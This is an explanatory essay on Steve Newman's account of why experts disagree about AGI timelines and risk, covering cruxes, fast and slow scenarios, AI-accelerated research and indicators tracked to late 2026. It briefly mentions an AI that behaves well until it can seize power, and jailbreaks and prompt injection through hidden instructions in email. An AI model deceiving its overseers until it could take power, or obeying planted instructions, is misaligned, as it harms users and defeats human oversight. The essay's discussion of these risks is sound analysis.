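# Steve Newman on why informed people disagree about AI timelines and risk

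## The disagreement, and the questions Newman finds beneath it

Steve Newman is a software entrepreneur who writes about the pace and consequences of artificial intelligence (AI). His main subject is why people who follow the technology closely, and who have much the same information, disagree widely about when human-level AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. He tries to identify the factual questions behind those differences and the evidence that would answer them.

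Newman says he co-founded Writely, the start-up that became Google Docs, and later founded Scalyr, which the security company SentinelOne bought in 2021. According to *Steve Newman*, a short profile from the Roots of Progress Institute, he has been technical founder at eight start-ups and turned to AI on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4. He renamed his newsletter from "Am I Stronger Yet?" to Second Thoughts in spring 2025, when he announced the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a nonprofit that brings together experts who disagree.

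In that announcement, Second Thoughts' *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*, Newman compared two forecasts. The first, AI 2027, is a scenario by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others, in which superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in as little as three years. The second came from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the forecasting group Epoch AI, who had just appeared on an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away". Newman considered both teams highly qualified, but wrote that after 40 years in technology he did not understand how their projections related to each other.

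Some of the gap comes from the headlines, which set three years against 30 when the forecasts were closer to three to six years and 15 to 20. Erdil told Patel that he expected an AI able to do literally everything a remote worker does in about 2045, and Besiroglu put it roughly five years sooner. Both had by then left Epoch to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They also did not speak for an Epoch consensus, since Epoch had released a debate on the same subject a few weeks earlier, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (Erdil and Barnett, 2025). Three of the AI 2027 forecasters had median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published, as they later disclosed in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

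That still leaves a large difference, and the two camps reason differently. Besiroglu counted the major abilities that AI had gained over the previous decade, such as game play, language and abstract reasoning. AI gained about one every three years, while developers increased the computing power used in training by nine or ten orders of magnitude. Besiroglu saw room for perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude before the cost took up a sizable share of world output. At the old ratio of abilities to computing power, that would yield about one more major ability, and he thought several were missing. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect a break in that pattern because they think AI will automate AI research. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from their group, the AI Futures Project, puts the start of such a self-improvement loop 2 to 10 years away.

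Someone who expects advanced AI to arrive late may still expect it to have a large effect. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt there will be an intelligence explosion, but they still expect explosive economic growth.

### Cruxes, timelines and AGI

A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach some stated level. A crux is a question whose answer would change the view of at least one side. When Patel interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu, he asked how far Erdil would shift if AI could book a flight by the end of 2026. That was not a crux, because Erdil already expected it by the end of 2025 and thought it showed little, since hardly anyone's job consists of booking flights. Besiroglu gave an example of a crux when he said he would change his mind substantially if an AI could download an arbitrary new video game that was not in its training data and play it to the end.

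Most timelines refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people use for quite different things. Newman (2025), in *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, defines it as AI able to take over more than 95% of economic activity from humans at a competitive cost, including any jobs created in future. This is a high bar. It covers physical work as well as office work, and a system that does a job at ten times a person's wage does not qualify. If displaced workers move into new occupations that AI cannot yet fill, those occupations count too. Newman chose this level because he expects world-changing effects, good and bad, to begin at around that point.

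Others set the bar lower. In Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander counts an AI as AGI if it is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs, so a system could pass without being able to replace plumbers or nurses. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had already arrived. He was answering a podcaster whose unusual test was whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Huang and Newman could agree on every fact about current systems and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

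Newman's definition of AGI is hard to test. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that if AGI means AI with transformative effects, people can recognise it only in retrospect. The objection only partly applies to Newman, because he asks what AI could replace, not what firms have replaced. But nobody could check on the day a model came out whether it could replace people across 95% of the economy, especially in jobs that do not yet exist.

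### Five questions under the policy debate

A few months before he posed the puzzle, Newman had listed his cruxes in Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* (late 2024), which begins with two polemics. The investor Marc Andreessen names "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he considers enemies of progress. Daniel Faggella, from the opposite side, compares the AI labs' talk of safety to oil companies' talk of cutting emissions. Newman thinks the real disagreement often lies in unstated assumptions about the future, although both passages read as attacks on the other side's values. Opponents of regulation, he writes, generally think AI will not be that big a deal, while its supporters believe AI could soon have a massive impact. He then sets out five questions.

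**How much impact, and when?** Newman puts this question first. He quotes Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). In October 2023, Christiano gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the sun's entire energy output, about 20 trillion times what the world now uses. Two months earlier, the economist Tyler Cowen had guessed that advanced AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual US growth. Over ten years, that would leave the economy about 2.5% to 5% larger than otherwise.

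The two statements do not strictly conflict, because Christiano gave the probability of an extreme outcome and Cowen gave a best guess, but they suggest very different priorities. Someone who expects human labor to be obsolete within a few years will want to strengthen cyber defenses, prepare for automated warfare and pass safety rules now, while someone who expects half a point of growth will see no need to hurry. Newman also breaks the question into parts that can be answered separately: whether AI will be able to act in the physical world, whether progress will stop near human level, and how much regulation, scarce resources and slow adoption by companies will limit AI's effects.

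**Could a catastrophe come without warning?** People who fear this have in mind an engineered pandemic, a military conflict that escalates at machine speed, or an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power. Newman quotes Alexander, who likened opposition to an AI safety bill to the argument that nuclear plants need no safety measures because none has yet melted down. He contrasts this with the view of Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, because it would regulate on the basis of "almost entirely speculative risks". Ball had never heard a persuasive argument that waiting for evidence would mean acting too late. Newman points out that Ball's position requires clear signs of danger to appear well before a true catastrophe becomes possible. Legislators can wait for those signs if they will come in time, but not if a sudden jump in capability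 could come first.

**Can countries cooperate?** The policy proposal A Narrow Path calls for an international system to oversee AI, on the grounds that development by one country alone would provoke the others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay Situational Awareness forecasts AGI by 2027, thinks such a deal would collapse because each party would have an enormous incentive to break it if a three-month lead could decide the contest. He wants the United States and its allies to win the race first and then negotiate from strength. Racing makes sense if cooperation is impossible, but otherwise it is needlessly destabilizing. Unlike the answers to the first two questions, the answer to this one depends partly on what governments believe it to be, since a state that expects its rivals to cheat will start racing.

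**One dominant power, or many?** In what Newman calls a unipolar world, a single country, international body or AI controls everything. Proponents fear arms races and terrorists who could use their own powerful AI to cause a catastrophe. Critics answer that the single controller might be corrupt or misaligned, and that spreading power out is safer. Newman traces much of this disagreement to the technological question of whether AI will favor attack or defense. If defense has the advantage, many powers can coexist because each can protect itself, which would favor parallel development in several countries. If attack has the advantage, one rogue system might overpower all rivals by surprise, which would favor a single project or a race by whichever side one trusts. Newman thinks that views on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, depend largely on this question and the one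 about catastrophe.

**Should AIs have rights?** Newman reports that people generally agree today's chatbots do not have feelings, but disagree about later systems that may be self-aware and pursue their own goals. If such systems deserve moral consideration, shutting one down might be murder, and forcing it to do constant unpleasant work might be cruel. Some people conclude that developers should avoid building sophisticated AIs at all. Newman concedes that his method may not work for this question, because even in hindsight people may be unable to settle with facts whether an AI had moral status.

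### How far the disputes are about facts

Aschenbrenner fits poorly with the simple form of Newman's thesis. He expects AGI as early as most advocates of regulation do, but he wants the United States to go faster. Newman can account for this because Aschenbrenner also gives a different answer on cooperation. But that means a person's view of how big AI will be predicts little about their politics unless we also know their other answers.

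People who agree on every forecast can also disagree because their values differ. Suppose two people agree that delaying a powerful system by a year would cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The delay is worth having if the loss from a catastrophe is more than 100 times the loss from the delay, which includes medical treatments that come late and liberties that the state restricts. Someone who puts that ratio at 50 will refuse the delay, while someone who puts it at 1,000, perhaps because they give great weight to people not yet born, will accept it. No further evidence about AI will settle the ratio. Ball's objection to SB 1047 is partly of this sort, because he worried about the precedent for other promising technologies, and a better estimate of the risk from AI would not remove that worry.

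People who disagree about the facts can also agree on what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually as electricity did, wrote the Asterisk statement with their AI 2027 rivals. Both sides want developers to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to test models, and governments to build the expertise to follow the industry. Both oppose giving current AIs autonomous control of critical systems. People can support measures like these without first settling the timeline. The factual dispute matters far more for expensive or drastic steps, such as racing ahead or halting development.

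A deeper objection is that the two sides may not share a list of questions. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe each camp as having a worldview, meaning a set of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of reading evidence and possibly values that reinforce one another. Alexander, who also worked on AI 2027, treats AI's ability to improve itself as a central crux. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss it because they think the main obstacles lie outside the technology and better technical design cannot remove them. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens, so it is also a crux for them, though a weaker one.

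Newman's category of "facts" can usefully be divided further. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on the AI risk debate by Truong, Puranam and Koçak, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Most of Newman's questions are causal. They are about what would follow if AI reached a certain level, and two people who agree about the present can answer them differently.

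The best measurement of how persistent such differences are comes from an experiment the Forecasting Research Institute ran in spring 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them forecasters with strong track records. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued and looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. One of the best cruxes they found was whether evaluators would discover dangerous abilities such as autonomous replication, but learning the answer should close only about 5% of the gap.

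This study was small, and the organizers chose people because they disagreed strongly, but it still supports half of Newman's case. The participants were arguing about the probability of an event, which is a matter of fact, and neither side had to care less about human extinction to reach its number. The study is much less encouraging for the hope that evidence from the next few years will bring the sides together. The two groups gave similar odds that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains (90% for the skeptics and 88% for the worried group), but they disagreed about what would come next. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

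## Two scenarios for AGI and what separates them

Newman put the timeline question first on his list, and in January 2025 he tried to break it into smaller ones. He published the result in his newsletter as "Are We on the Brink of AGI?" and on the forum LessWrong as "What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?", where people who expect AGI soon argued with him at length. He wrote two scenarios, the slowest he could make a good argument for and the fastest he could describe "with a straight face", and looked for where they differed. Each difference is a possible crux, because it is something that has to happen in one scenario and doesn't happen in the other.

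The slow scenario leaves out wars, other catastrophes and any deliberate pause. It stops in 2035, when AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone and has disrupted some large companies and job markets, but the overall order of things is much the same. In the fast scenario, AI does most of the work of improving AI, and AGI could arrive around the end of 2028. Some readers disagreed that these scenarios were the outer limits. Kokotajlo thought the fast scenario was more likely, while another commenter thought the slow one was close to a median forecast and the fast one would be a miracle.

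### Training data

From 2018 to 2023, developers improved language models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. In the slow scenario, progress from this approach slows because good new text is hard to find and the cost of larger models is hard to justify. Developers still release some bigger models with broader knowledge of the world in 2025 or 2026, but the improvement is smaller than from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

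In the fast scenario, video and commissioned human work fill some of the data gaps, and synthetic data, which machines generate, fills the rest. Early attempts to use synthetic data ran into "model collapse", in which models deteriorate as they learn from machine output. Newman cites OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 as signs that developers could overcome this. If they can, a lab with enough computing power can make all the data it needs. As AI tools take over more of the engineering, computing power also begins to replace staff, until it alone limits progress. The lab can generate data and run experiments at many smaller sites, wherever there is electricity, so it does not need one enormous data center.

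One commenter objected that a model trained on another model's output cannot normally outperform that model. A developer can keep only the best answers, but needs a way to identify them. That is easy for a math problem with a known solution or a program that must pass tests, and much harder for a marketing plan. The success of o1 and o3 is therefore good evidence for synthetic data only where a machine can check the answer. Much of the disagreement about data is over whether skills learned on such problems transfer to others.

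### Generalization beyond encapsulated tasks

Newman calls a task encapsulated if it needs little outside context and has a clear right answer. In the slow scenario, reasoning models keep producing impressive benchmark results but improve only on encapsulated tasks, and users find them unreliable even there. Problems that would take a person more than a few hours are especially hard for them. These problems involve too many possible steps to try without strategy and taste, which nobody knows how to train into a model, and they require detailed knowledge that a worker can look up or ask for but the model can't access. In the fast scenario, developers extend the same training to problems without clear answers. Newman admitted that he had no clear idea how they could do this quickly, but he included it because he thought the scenario would fail without it.

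Newman had thin evidence for his claim that o1 and o3 had improved little on open-ended work. Julius Simonelli, who read a draft, asked how anyone could know this when performance on such work is so hard to measure. Newman replied that he was relying on users' impressions, on OpenAI's description of o1 as an advance mainly in math, science and coding, and on a vague memory of other benchmarks. He also gave a counterexample from Dean Ball, who had been impressed by how a version of o1 answered a question about Beethoven's music and the development of the piano.

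Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, went further than Newman. Ruthenis suspected that developers were improving almost nothing except what they could measure, so AI would get better at every well-defined test without ever becoming transformative. Kokotajlo answered that a skill can improve steadily for years before anyone notices. Suppose GPT-2 was four standard deviations below the average person at innovation and reliability, GPT-3 three, GPT-4 two and o1 one. Users would have seen no original ideas from AI so far, yet one more step of the same size would bring it to the human average. Newman said his own sense was closer to Ruthenis's.

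Both accounts fit what people could observe in early 2025, so Kokotajlo asked what future result would distinguish between them. Ruthenis first suggested an AI inventing a new field of science, but Kokotajlo thought that by then there would be little time left to act on the answer. Ruthenis then suggested a model that could solve harder and harder research problems the longer it worked on them, with little extra human supervision. Kokotajlo expected something like this to appear before AGI, so both could use it as a test.

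### Missing abilities and the 2028 argument

Developers in both scenarios try to build agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over a long period with little supervision. In the slow scenario, these agents mostly work poorly. They manage subtasks badly, get distracted by irrelevant information and fall for scams, and commentators are still announcing "the Year of the Agent" well past 2030. To fix these faults, researchers need breakthroughs as large as reasoning models or the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), and they make one only every few years.

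In the fast scenario, the breakthroughs come sooner. One probably lets AI keep and revise its own notes and to-do lists. Another is continuous learning, which would let a model get better at selling a product over 500 sales pitches, or make progress on a hard problem after several days of trying. Continuous learning would also help AI improve AI. Without it, a model has no deep knowledge of research published after its training data was collected, including the latest techniques for building models.

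Newman used the need for breakthroughs to estimate the earliest plausible date for AGI. He counted about 22 months from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to the expected release of o3 in January 2025. In that time he saw one major breakthrough, reinforcement learning on machine-generated chains of reasoning. Since AGI would need at least several more, he reasoned that it should take at least twice as long, or 44 months from January 2025. That runs to September 2028, and Newman wrote that he had a hard time imagining AGI before the end of that year. Larger budgets and help from AI might speed up progress, but researchers would also be using up the easy sources of data, chips and talent while their systems grew more complex.

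He thought an earlier date would require more or less all of three further developments:

- Researchers make several major, unexpected advances within about two years, and these address the main gaps, such as continuous learning and long-range planning.
- Small improvements in training cross a threshold and suddenly produce large gains in abilities such as planning.
- Algorithms become efficient so quickly that developers can run advanced AI on a massive scale despite the limits on chip production.

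The argument is weakest in how it counts breakthroughs. Newman took his rate from a single interval containing a single event, and he did not define a breakthrough. At one every 22 months, two would take until September 2028 but three would take until mid-2030, so "several" implies a later date than the one he gave. Another commenter listed seven comparable advances since about 2015, including the transformer and chain-of-thought prompting. At that pace, about one every 17 months, three more would arrive by spring 2029. Kokotajlo also used the rate of breakthroughs to challenge the slow scenario, asking why AI would still lack these abilities in 2035 if such advances come at least once every five years. Newman declined to defend his numbers, which he called "handwavy", and said he would love to see a more rigorous analysis.

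The count also assumes that each missing ability needs its own breakthrough. One commenter pointed out that a language researcher in 2015 might have expected something like ChatGPT to require separate advances in parsing, word meaning and world knowledge, among other things, and that scaling provided them all. If reinforcement learning on long tasks teaches models to take notes, plan and adapt because those habits earn reward, a list of missing abilities will overstate the work that remains. Newman later became less sure of the list. His August 2025 post *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* says that current AI is not AGI but that he does not know why. Memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight are possible explanations, but each is debatable.

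### Diffusion

In the slow scenario, people learn to separate out the parts of their work that AI can do, and productivity rises in many industries. Inertia, regulation and entrenched interests keep adoption slow and uneven, as in the early years of the internet. In the fast scenario, those obstacles matter less because AI can take on a job and adapt to it much as a new employee would.

Newman thinks that whether slow adoption suggests AGI is far off depends on why adoption is slow. If regulators or established interests keep capable AI out of an industry, progress toward AGI can continue unless they also hold up the labs. The wider economy might then lag until AI was so far ahead of people that firms had strong reasons to find a way around the barriers. But if firms hold back out of inertia, this may be because AI still requires them to rearrange too much of their work. That would suggest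 AI is not very flexible, which favors the slow scenario. The share of firms using AI can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't show why the other firms aren't using it.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Newman considered this probably the most important question. In the fast scenario, AI first becomes far better than people at self-contained math and coding but remains weak at other parts of research, such as deciding what to investigate. Human creativity still limits progress, but AI designs, runs and evaluates so many experiments that researchers come across useful discoveries by chance. Those discoveries lead to better AI, which speeds up the next round.

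In the slow scenario the labs adopt AI just as eagerly, but it speeds up their researchers by only a factor of two. Newman explains the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole job gains when only part of it becomes faster:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI can do and s is how many times faster it makes that share. Newman gives the example of a person who can hand half of a job to AI, which does it ten times faster, and notes that overall productivity less than doubles. The formula puts the increase, for which he gives no figure, at 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times. Even if AI did its half instantly, the other half would take as long as before, so output could never more than double. The law gives the factor of two in Newman's slow scenario if AI can do about half of AI research extremely fast, though he does not derive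 it from particular numbers. For a tenfold speedup, AI would have to do at least 90% of the work.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, asked what Newman would conclude if AI made a lab's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster by January 2027. Greenblatt put the chance of this at about 20%. Newman said he would infer that something close to AGI already existed, because the last tasks to automate would depend on taste and unwritten knowledge. Greenblatt thought a less capable system might produce the same speedup if it did ordinary engineering, debugging and monitoring very quickly and cheaply.

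Greenblatt also questioned whether p stays fixed. Suppose researchers split their time equally between two equally good ways to improve AI, and AI makes the first 30 times faster but is useless for the second. If they keep that split, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of about 1.9. If they all move to the first, the gain could exceed tenfold, depending on how soon returns there diminish. In practice, Greenblatt expected such changes to make about a twofold difference.

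Newman answered that he had never led a team that was more than about five times as productive as he was alone, because junior engineers need explanations and their work needs checking. He conceded that none of his 35 years in software had been in an AI lab. Greenblatt replied that AI engineers would work around the clock at ten times human speed, and that a lab could instruct one and then copy it many times.

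Ruthenis doubted that faster engineers would matter much, because labs already use all their computing power and the scarce skill is choosing which idea to try at full scale. Ruthenis allowed for a doubling at most. Part of this objection is about how fast AI improves, whereas Greenblatt's tenfold figure was for the work researchers get done. He accepted that a shortage of computing power could keep AI itself from improving ten times faster.

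In April 2025 Newman applied the argument to AI 2027 in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He called the scenario the best-researched case for short timelines, though his own timelines were substantially longer. In the discussion that followed, he imagined that AI research consists of 200 activities, and that AI is much better than people at 190 of them but hardly better at the other ten. If those ten make up at least 1% of the work, progress could speed up by at most 100 times.

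That ceiling holds only if the last 1% goes at human speed, as someone pointed out in a reply. AI researchers that are no better than people at those ten activities but 30 times faster would raise the ceiling to 3,000 times. One of the AI 2027 forecasters, commenting on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, agreed with Greenblatt about bottlenecks but accepted another of Newman's criticisms, that forecasts made like plans tend to be too optimistic. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman acknowledged that he had misunderstood what the forecasters meant by a superhuman AI researcher. He still found the highest speedups hard to accept, but said his intuition might be wrong.

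Even a large speedup may not lead to further speedups. In 2023 Newman, who posts on LessWrong as snewman, discussed a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which the efficiency of AI software doubles r times whenever cumulative research doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last if r is above 1 and takes longer if r is below 1. Davidson gave about a 65% chance to the accelerating case, though he did not expect the acceleration to last indefinitely. Newman thought r might fall as AI approached human level, because AI would then have less to learn from text written by people. He imagined a GPT-8 with an IQ of 180 that designs a successor with an IQ of 190, which designs one with an IQ of 195, and so on without ever passing 200.

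### The 2023 exchange with Kokotajlo

Several of these cruxes go back to late 2023, when Newman replied to *AI Timelines*, a LessWrong dialogue between Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The three had compared forecasts of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, gave a median of four years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40.

Newman's test case was a software project that would take a skilled engineer a week, and he named two abilities that language models lacked. They had no long-term memory for keeping track of a project, and they had learned to produce finished work in one pass, without the exploration, drafts and revisions that a long project requires. He did not expect larger models to solve this, because little training data recorded how people work through a problem over days or weeks. He considered existing workarounds, such as letting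 a model search stored documents, too rigid for messy work. He also doubted that success in competitions would carry over to jobs. In high school he had won two silver medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and had been programming for almost ten years, but he thought he would have been of little use to an engineering team at the time.

Kokotajlo agreed that AGI would need both abilities but thought they were already improving. He argued that the workarounds might be good enough after a few years of tinkering. He would admit he had been "totally wrong" if four years passed without significant progress.

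They also argued over "schlep", the tedious work of turning a raw model into a product that works in real conditions. Kokotajlo had used it to explain why GPT-4 was producing so little economic value. Newman asked why, in that case, no lab had shown a single substantial software project done by AI under friendly conditions. Kokotajlo replied that he was making a smaller claim, that even a century of schlep would not let the models of 2023 replace 99% of remote workers but could make them produce at least ten times as much economic value. He compared them to the internet of 2000, whose hardware could already have supported many services that took years to appear. Newman accepted this, so schlep was no longer a crux between them.

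The remaining disagreement was about dates. Newman did not confidently rule out a solution to the two problems by 2030, but he considered a usable one unlikely by 2027. He thought Kokotajlo was underrating Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for the law. Kokotajlo said he had allowed for it, since he could easily picture AGI in 2025 and had doubled the time. His second argument extended existing trends without assuming any plan, so the law did not apply to it. Cotra later shortened her timeline but wrote that her intuitions were somewhat closer to Newman's.

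Kokotajlo proposed that they find something to bet on, and Newman suggested two measures of a coding AI. The first was how long it could usefully work before anyone checked on it. The second, which he preferred, was the task length at which it could independently complete 80% of real jobs. He defined task length as the time a reasonably skilled engineer who already knew the code would need. He chose 80% because an unreliable system might reach a lower threshold by luck, and a much higher one might require superhuman skill. He did not specify a task length, and he could not think of a test that would measure memory or exploratory work directly.

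## The signs Newman proposed, and what has happened since

Newman wrote the two scenarios to turn their differences into leading indicators, signs that people outside the labs would see if AGI were only a few years away. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* lists nine.

| Indicator | What Newman was looking for | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad progress in reasoning | Superhuman scores on very hard tests, and gains on problems without clear answers | Largely in math and coding, unclear elsewhere |
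| Work beyond the chat window | AI drafts a marketing campaign after finding the brand rules and past results itself | Partly |
| Robustness | Fewer silly mistakes, more resistance to deliberate trickery | Unclear |
| Adoption of agents | Agents that plan coherently for hours in open environments | Mainly in software |
| Long tasks in real use | Users find longer waits and higher costs worthwhile | Yes in software |
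| Use beyond early adopters | AI fits into a job as a new hire would | Not yet |
| Continued scaling | A model larger than its contemporaries, with gains on many fronts | Unclear |
| Capital spending | Geometric growth in spending on data centers | Yes |
| Breakthroughs | At least one a year as important as reasoning models | Depends on the definition |

If AI was on the fast path, Newman expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. Slow, unreliable progress on several would be strong evidence that AGI was not close. A shortfall on one or two would matter less, because AI might make up for it with its speed, breadth of knowledge and ability to try a problem 1,000 times. This test is more useful for ruling out early AGI than for confirming it.

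### What readers objected to

Newman set few numerical thresholds, and several commenters on LessWrong suggested signs that would be easier to measure. One suggested comparing the market value of Nvidia, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft with that of other technology companies, since investors already weigh many vague signs at once. Another proposed measuring how long a research idea takes to get from publication to a good product, which should shrink if AI is speeding up research. A third wanted "anti-saturated" benchmarks, tests on which AI still scored close to zero, because AI was approaching the maximum score on the popular ones.

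Thane Ruthenis thought his doubts about language models could be refuted quickly, if agents displaced large numbers of experienced software engineers in 2025 or 2026. Otherwise, he expected his view to gain support only slowly, year after year.

Another commenter thought AI had already overtaken the average adult in almost all respects. Newman asked whether the commenter had automated 90% of what they did at a computer that day, and pointed out that AI was still hopeless at planning a weekend away. The commenter replied that nobody would hand those tasks to a random person of average ability either. They guessed that a business could delegate more than half of such a person's work to AI, but probably not yet 80%. Newman told Kokotajlo that people too often treat AI capability as a single number that rises over time, and that he would be satisfied if they talked a bit less about benchmark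 scores and more about his indicators, or a better set.

### Reasoning and open-ended work

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of extremely difficult math problems. In August 2025 Newman wrote in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* that AI's performance on it was arguably superhuman. He had named FrontierMath as a place to look for such scores, so by his own account this part of the first indicator had come true, or nearly so, within the first year.

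It does little to distinguish the two scenarios, though, because the slow one also included ever more impressive FrontierMath results, with the gains confined to encapsulated tasks. In the same essay, Newman also said he thought models mostly solved these problems "the wrong way", with an obscure theorem or a long brute-force calculation. His instinct was that solving them with insight would not be a small step.

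The Remote Labor Index provides better evidence on generalization. It tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects, so the index was close to the anti-saturated benchmark that the LessWrong commenter wanted.

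Toward the end of the first year of Newman's test, skill at problems with checkable answers had carried over very little to work of this kind. The score predates the agents of 2026, so it does not show what AI can do now. Even a much higher score would not settle the question. In a freelance project, the client has already decided what to ask for, which makes the work easier to hand over than most of a permanent job.

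AI has also struggled to run businesses. In 2025, readers of Second Thoughts discussed an AI shopkeeper called Claudius, and one of them blamed such failures on AI's inability to keep track of things like net profit and the cost of stock. A year later, the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* still included a segment on how AI struggles to run a business.

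### Agents and long tasks

The slow scenario's prediction that agents would mostly work poorly failed first in software. *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025) described programmers who had stopped doing their jobs directly and spent their time improving the AI agents that did them. Jesse Vincent's agents had to ask clarifying questions, propose a design, write a plan and create tests before writing any code. Their 1,600-word instruction file included a requirement to record failed approaches in a journal. Vincent then used the system to write new skills for itself. Some of these teams spent thousands of dollars a day on AI, which is what Newman had meant by users finding the cost worthwhile.

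Newman wrote that his confidence that full automation of software engineering was years away was "shaken, but not yet broken". As far as he knew, all these teams were working on small, new projects, and they naturally chose tasks that suited their tools. He also expected agents to go wrong on complex, novel problems, for instance by persisting with an approach that could not work.

The largest project a team at Microsoft had reported working on was its own set of AI tools. Newman thought that if the method was going to spread beyond a niche, there should be many more such teams, ready-made tools replacing home-built ones, and use on large projects and perhaps outside software engineering. There was already a hint of wider use. Liu Xiaopai, a Chinese programmer with one or two dozen profitable products, had Claude Code think up 10,000 web addresses for a new product and check overnight which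 were available.

By May 2026, engineers often had many agents working at once and could use more AI output in a day than a casual user might in a year, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Demand was strong enough to push up the rental price of four-year-old chips, which had been falling. Adoption was much lower elsewhere. Serious Insights' *State of AI 2026 Mid-Year Analysis* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, in which 88% of organizations used AI but the share deploying agents was below 10% in nearly every business function.

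### Robustness

Newman expected that on the fast path AI would become harder to trick as it got better at reasoning. He was thinking of jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to ignore its safeguards, and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the model will read.

AI was still making odd mistakes in the first year of the test. Newman noted in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* that leading models could solve PhD-level problems in math and science but could not reliably tell which questions needed thought. Three months later, Vincent's instructions still forbade his agents to patch the symptom of a bug without finding its cause. Checks like these make agents more reliable, but Newman thought an agent reviewing its own work could still miss subtle mistakes. None of this shows whether agents have become harder to trick, because an agent that checks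 its work carefully could still obey an instruction hidden in an email.

### Use beyond early adopters

The AI Index's 88% figure means that most organizations use AI in some form, but not that they depend on it or gain much from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

This is the weakest result on Newman's list. If AI could step into a job the way a new hire does, more companies should be seeing an effect on their profits. The labor market also looks more like the slow scenario so far. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, found pockets of disruption and some evidence of weaker demand for young white-collar workers, but not an "AI jobs apocalypse". Unemployment among new US graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, and AI may be part of the reason.

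### Scaling, spending and breakthroughs

Newman hoped to see a larger model with broad gains, preferably before the end of 2025. That August, he wrote in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* that it wasn't clear anyone had deployed a model larger than GPT-4, though GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 might be somewhat bigger. He did not conclude that scaling had failed, since labs were already short of chips, and a larger model would have attracted more users while reducing the number they could serve.

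Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. In January 2025, a LessWrong commenter had estimated that deployed models were trained with about 10^26 operations and expected 500 times as much by 2028. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability, but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

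Bigger training runs were a poor test of the fast path because Newman's own fast scenario had models staying the same size or shrinking while better data and training methods improved them.

The evidence on spending is clearer. Second Thoughts reported in May 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months and had grown by a factor of 1,000 since the start of 2022. Steady doubling at that rate would give a factor of only about 170, so growth must have been faster earlier or the estimates must differ. Chip prices have not fallen fast enough to allow either rate of growth without a steep rise in spending. The temporary pullback in investment that Newman thought possible in his slow scenario has not happened.

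Breakthroughs are harder to count because Newman never defined one. He particularly wanted to see continuous learning and access to "knowledge in the world". Agents now have a version of that access, since they keep journals, plans and reusable skills in files. Files can also stand in for some continuous learning, but the model that reads them does not change. Newman doubted in August 2025 that this substitute would scale to large projects. A person who finishes one part of a project understands the rest slightly better, but a separate agent that loses its memory after each subtask does not.

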